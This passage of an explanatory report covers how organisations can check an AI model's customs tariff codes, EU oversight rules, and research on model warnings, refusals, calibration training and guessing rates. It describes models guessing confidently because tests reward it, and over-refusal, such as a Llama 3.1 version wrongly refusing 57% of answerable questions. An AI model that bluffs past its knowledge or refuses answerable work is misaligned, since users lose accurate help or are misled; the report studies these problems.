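| Software checks every code against fixed rules | Only errors that break a rule | Very little after setup |

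Full review makes sense when a single error could be disastrous, because a person sees every output before anyone acts on it. But it is slow, and staying alert is hard when errors are rare. A reviewer of the better system would read 49 right codes for every wrong one. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly changed only 1% of the 980 right codes, they would add about 10 mistakes, more than the eight they caught. Shaw and Nave note that deferring to a system can be the best policy when it is more accurate than the person using it.

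Random audits are a poor way to catch errors, since an audit of 10% of the codes leaves about 90% of the mistakes in place. But they give a fair estimate of the error rate and can reveal a change after the vendor updates the model. If 12 errors remain in the 1,000 codes after review and the manager audits 100 codes, she has more than a one in four chance of finding none, so she should add up the results over several months. She should also audit costly goods more heavily.

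Planted errors measure the part of the formula that she knows least about. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 40%. She can then estimate how many real errors they missed:

*errors missed = real errors caught × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate*

If the checkers caught 40% of the 50 planted errors and eight real errors over the same period, they probably missed about 12 real errors (8 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4). With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 28% to 54%, so they could have missed between 7 and 21.

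The planted errors have to be as convincing as real ones. The best source is the pre-purchase trial, which produced wrong codes with the assistant's own explanations. Errors that the manager makes up may be easier to spot, which would make the reviewers look better than they are. Planting 50 at once would raise the share of wrong codes from 2% to nearly 7%, which could make reviewers unusually alert, so she should spread them over several months. She should tell staff about the practice beforehand, show them what they missed, and make sure nobody files a planted code.

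A second reader who hasn't seen the assistant's answer can't be swayed by its prose. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who worked alone did better than those who had access to a wrong answer. But when the system is more accurate than the reader, most disagreements will come from the reader's mistakes. In the table's example, the broker would have to resolve about 165 disagreements, and the assistant would be right in 147 of them. At these prices, a second reading pays for itself only if a wrong code costs nearly $1,000, so it suits the most expensive goods or a system with a high error rate. It also can't find an error that the reader and the assistant both make.

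Software checks are cheap, and fatigue doesn't make them less accurate. A program can confirm that a tariff code exists and that the lines of an invoice add up. Shipping container numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other characters, which lets a program detect most copying mistakes. A catalogue search for each title would probably have exposed the two Crawford books. But a rule can't establish that a real code is the right one for the goods, or that a real article supports the sentence that cites it. Another AI model could attempt those checks, but the manager should test it with planted errors too.

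For the better system, the manager might run software checks on everything, have a second reader code the most expensive goods, and ask the broker to audit a sample of the rest. If she keeps ordinary reviewers for any of the goods, she can plant a few errors each month to test whether the reviewers are worth their cost. She can reduce the checking as good results accumulate and increase it again when the vendor changes the model. Whoever checks the codes also needs the authority to stop one, since executives in the Charter survey were more likely than other workers to use outputs they doubted.

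### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under the amended Article 14 of the AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables them to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output.

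When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the article also bars the organisation using it from acting on the identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

None of this applies yet. The EU has adopted the postponement the Commission proposed in 2025. For uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, the high-risk obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A private importer's tool for tariff codes would probably not count as high-risk,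 but a bank buying a system to assess loan applicants should prepare for these rules.

Legal scholars doubt that making reviewers aware of the problem will be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause overreliance. Experiments by Jones and colleagues somewhat support this doubt, because people often followed an assistant even after learning that it was unreliable.

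It is also hard to tell whether an organisation complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own bias. One practical measure would be the share of deliberately planted errors that overseers catch, but Article 14 does not require organisations to measure this and sets no minimum.

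## Deciding whether models should state their limits more forcefully

Human checking would cost less if the assistant marked the codes it was most likely to have gotten wrong, because the manager could then send only those to the broker. Assistant B already does something like this when it offers two codes and recommends a ruling.

Stating limits more forcefully could mean giving warnings more often, wording them more strongly, or declining to answer instead of guessing. Each helps the buyer only if people respond sensibly and the model flags or withholds the answers that are wrong.

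### How people respond to warnings

People's confidence followed the wording of the answers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, who then estimated what would have happened if that wording had matched the model's internal confidence. They used a rule with two cut-off points, θ₁ and θ₂:

*"I am not sure" if internal confidence is θ₁ or lower; "I am somewhat sure" if it is between θ₁ and θ₂; "I am sure" if it is higher than θ₂*

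They kept only the judgments where the participant happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen. Among these, both gaps narrowed for all three models. The evidence that people had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini (Bayes factors above 100) and moderate for PaLM 2 (Bayes factor of 6.5).

This was a simulation, since nobody used an assistant that followed the rule. The matched wording also gave people a better idea of which answers were wrong, but it didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions themselves because they still didn't know the right answers. A warning is therefore most useful to someone who can pass the question on, as the manager can to her broker.

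In the 2024 study "I'm Not Sure, But...", Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with first-person doubt, people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, and their answers were more accurate. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

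In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied refusals by showing 599 people a chatbot's replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct, and others contained false information that the researchers got models to invent. Most participants also saw two or four refusals, either with or without a short reason, such as the AI having found conflicting information.

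People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred invented answers to refusals even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Invented answers also seemed more confident than refusals. When the chatbot refused two questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance.

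Seeing the chatbot refuse some questions did not make its other answers seem more accurate or confident. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people don't automatically take a refusal as a sign that a system is selective about what it answers. In this study, that inference would have been wrong, because the researchers rotated the refusals across questions instead of having the chatbot refuse the harder ones, and exactly half of the remaining answers in every group were invented. A model that abstained when it was likely to be wrong would get a larger share of its other answers right. Researchers would have to test such a model to find out whether people would notice, probably with feedback on the correct answers.

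People who already distrust a system may need a different message from people who trust it too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed patients, while laypeople answered school science questions. On each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their minds. Afterwards they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

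The researchers then had the assistant give reasons against its own answer when users' trust was high, and reasons for it when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones) by up to 38%, though the groups had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. The method also depended on asking people how much they trusted the AI, because the researchers could not predict this well enough from behaviour.

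An assistant that argues harder whenever a user has doubts could do harm if the doubts are justified. In Kim and colleagues' later experiment with the assistant Theta, explanations made participants more likely to agree with wrong answers as well as right ones. Participants in *Adjust for Trust* learned the correct answer after every problem, which gave them some protection that a clerk may not have.

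### Disclaimers and warnings about a single answer

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice appears with every answer, it can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. At best it lowers people's confidence in every answer, which could reduce their calibration error but not the discrimination gap.

Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 200 tariff codes wrong, a broker checks every code marked with a warning at $40 per code, and each error she catches saves the company $400. The table compares a general disclaimer with two sets of warnings on individual codes.

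| | Codes marked | Wrong codes marked | Cost of checking | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | 200 | 20 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Selective warnings | 33 | 15 | $1,320 | $4,680 |
| Frequent warnings | 109 | 19 | $4,360 | $3,240 |

The selective warnings miss five errors, but they save the most money because 45% of the codes they mark are wrong, compared with 17% for the frequent warnings. If an error cost more than $760, the frequent warnings would be the better choice, so no single rate of warnings suits every buyer.

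The experiments described here did not directly compare general disclaimers with warnings about single answers. However, Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which showing a system's confidence in each prediction helped people decide which ones to trust, while information about its overall accuracy affected their general trust in it. A buyer needs both kinds of information. "This assistant gets 10% of customs codes wrong" would help the manager decide whether to buy the assistant, but it would not help a clerk find the wrong codes.

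### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling well because spelling has patterns, but it can't predict a person's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

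Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But developers want high scores on well-known tests, and most of these give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

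They propose that tests subtract points for errors and state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. For a model with a chance p of being right,

*expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)*

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows what happens to a guess with a 60% chance of being right.

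| Required confidence (t) | Penalty for an error | Expected score for the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The manager can work out her threshold from her costs. If the assistant abstains, she pays the broker $40. A right code saves her that fee, while a wrong one costs $400, which is $360 more than abstaining. An error therefore loses her nine times what a right answer saves, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Someone who wants ideas for an advertisement might set the threshold near zero, because a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds.

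Kalai and colleagues want to change the main tests because a few extra tests for false answers would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. They acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It puts a slightly wrong date in the same category as a dangerous medical error, and it leaves out other ways to show doubt, such as omitting an uncertain detail or asking a question.

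Training on people's ratings may also teach models to avoid hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters also disliked hedges such as "I'm not sure", though they slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones such as "I am absolutely sure". Training a model on their choices would therefore still discourage it from expressing uncertainty.

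### Training a model to report its confidence

If rewards trained models to guess, different rewards might train them to report uncertainty. Developers use reinforcement learning to train many models to reason. The model tries different answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

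Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and used this reward:

*reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²*

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, a measure that forecasters have long used. A model that is right 60% of the time would earn the following:

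| Stated confidence | Reward when right | Reward when wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

It earns most by stating 60%, its true accuracy. The formula for the average shows why this works at any level of accuracy:

*average reward = accuracy² − (stated confidence − accuracy)²*

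The second term disappears when the model states its true accuracy, and the first grows as the model gets more answers right. If training rewarded calibration alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Under this reward, that answer scores 0, less than an honest attempt with any chance of success.

The researchers tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares the result with ordinary training, both on HotpotQA and on six tests it had not trained on.

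| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 |
| Other tests, ordinary reward | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Other tests, calibration reward | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward made that confidence useful with almost no loss of accuracy. But on the other tests, confidence was still off by an average of 21 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A vendor that had trained a model this way on general questions would still need to check its confidence on tariff codes.

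Asking the model for its doubts did much less. When the researchers told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. Adding "tell me if you're unsure" to her questions probably won't help the manager much, although larger models may respond better than this small one did.

Other researchers train models to abstain instead of stating a percentage. R-Tuning, an earlier method, teaches a model to answer the questions it is confident about and refuse the rest. TruthRL, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) continue this work. One advantage of a stated confidence is that different buyers, such as a bank and an advertising agency, can apply different thresholds to the same answer, whereas the developer chooses the threshold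 for a model that abstains.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 factual questions in fields such as business, health and law. At the time, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a hard question, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The company measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer:

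*guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)*

It calls this the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the figures for Google's two Gemini models, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives those for OpenAI's models.

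| Model, autumn 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

These models are all ranked on tests that reward guessing, yet some guess much more than others. The tests can't fully explain that difference, so developers evidently have a good deal of choice in how much their models guess.

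The guessing rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, answers six wrongly and abstains on four, for a guessing rate of 60%. Another gets 40 right, answers six wrongly and abstains on 54, for a rate of 10%. The first model's answers are more reliable despite its higher rate, since 94% of them are right, compared with 87% of the second's.

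For some models, the published scores are enough to work out the full breakdown of answers. Artificial Analysis also calculates a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. The figures in Gemini 4 Carbon's row follow from its net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11%.

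| Out of 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. It would be the better choice only if an error did less than about half as much harm as a right answer did good. For the manager, an error is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, so Carbon would be far better, though she would choose Fable 5.1 if she looked only at accuracy.

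These figures still don't show which model would do better on her shipments. The test measures recall of facts, but a customs product that looks up the tariff may guess less often than the model it runs on. The guessing rate also doesn't measure how confident the wrong answers sounded.

Developers can change the rate quickly. It fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this improvement did not reduce accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so OpenAI's models have not necessarily become worse again.

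Vendors may use the term "hallucination rate" for very different measures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2% later the same day. Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model was 51%. A buyer who sees a hallucination rate in a brochure should ask which questions the vendor used and what it divided the errors by.

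### The arguments over stronger warnings

Models often have information about their own errors that users lack, and wording that matches a model's internal confidence can give users some of that information. Warnings may also make people check more, as an unsure adviser did in Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing game.

Buyers may also get too few warnings if developers respond only to complaints. A clerk who sends a marked code to the broker and learns it was right knows the warning wasted $40, but a clerk who files an unmarked wrong code may never learn of the error. Users will therefore complain more about needless warnings than about missing ones, even if the missing ones cost more.

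The most common worry is that users will stop noticing warnings they see all the time. Nahar and colleagues found that reasons helped with two refusals but not with four, which suggests that users lose patience quickly, although the finding concerns satisfaction rather than attention. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, hedged wording still lowered people's confidence when each person judged 40 answers, but nobody used the system for months. The best reply is that developers should make warnings rarer and more accurate, because people have good reason to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. In the customs example, a clerk would learn to take a warning seriously if it was right 45% of the time.

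Warnings can also lead people to ignore useful answers. The doctors in *Adjust for Trust* rejected most of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust in it was low. Outright refusals can lose even more useful answers. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers among the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 57% of the questions it could have answered. A model can avoid much of this loss by giving its best answer along with its doubts and letting the user decide. This works less well for non-experts, who may take the answer and forget the doubts. When an error would be serious, it is safer for the model to abstain and send the case to an expert.

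In some work, a failed attempt does little harm. Artificial Analysis penalises guesses about facts, but accepts that attempts that might not work are useful when a model is writing new software. A programmer can run the code to check it. Stronger warnings are most valuable where errors are hard to detect, as with tariff codes.

Another objection is that people prefer confident models. Nahar and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, which suggests that people prefer getting an answer. But they rated the chatbot as a whole about equally well whether or not it refused questions. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale and were also worse at telling correct answers from invented ones. If a developer removed warnings to please this group, it would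 take help away from the people who need it most.

Sellers might still lose customers by being candid, especially if buyers compare products as the manager first did, with a dozen questions and no answer key. Recent results suggest that candour need not drive buyers away. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the company's overall index partly to fewer false answers. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, reports that in mid-November the two Gemini models with low guessing rates also held the top two places in Arena's ranking by users' votes.

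The results show only that a model can guess rarely and still be popular. They don't show that users voted for Gemini because it guesses less, since the models differ in many other ways and voters may have asked few questions that would have made Gemini abstain. GPT-6.2 Astra overtook Carbon on the overall index in November despite guessing far more often. Sellers' incentives also depend on what buyers measure, and a buyer who penalizes errors, as the manager did in her trial, gives sellers a reason to avoid guessing.

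The hardest objection to answer is that models' estimates of their own limits are unreliable. If a model has high confidence in a wrong answer, training it to state uncertainty more forcefully won't produce a warning. This training may even make the error more dangerous, because users who are used to good warnings will assume that an answer without one is safe. In the customs example, five wrong codes have no warning, and a clerk who checks only marked codes will file all five.

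Even so, imperfect warnings can be worth having. The unmarked codes in that example have an error rate of 3%, compared with 10% for all 200, so a clerk is right to trust them more. The manager can have the broker audit a random sample of the unmarked codes to find out whether the rate stays that low. Similarly, a developer can compare the model's confidence with its accuracy before release, using the kind of work customers will give it. If the two match poorly, stronger wording would only make people react more strongly to a bad signal, so developers should improve the match before they strengthen the wording.

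### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Versions from 2025 add that a model should mention its uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, and should take more care when a mistake could cause serious harm.

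Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should be calibrated, show neither more nor less confidence than it has, and admit when it doesn't know something. It also criticises unnecessary caveats and vague answers given out of excessive caution, and treats unhelpfulness as a real downside.

The main point of both documents is that a model's expressed confidence should match its knowledge. In them, OpenAI puts more emphasis on the consequences for the user, and Anthropic puts more on honesty. Neither company asks for forceful warnings in general or sets a number for how sure a model must be before it answers. OpenAI ranks an abstention above a wrong answer and below a right one, but this doesn't set a threshold, because the same ranking holds for every penalty in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, from a threshold of 1% to one of 99%.

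This makes it hard to judge whether the companies' models follow the documents. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both guess on at least half of the questions they can't answer correctly, which seems inconsistent with admitting ignorance. But the models may have expressed clear doubt about some of those guesses, and the guessing rate would not show it.

The manager can settle the matter for her own work by asking the vendor for an assistant that answers only when it is more than 90% sure. She can then use the broker's codes to check whether at least 90% of the answers near that threshold are right. She should count the abstentions separately, as she did in her trial.
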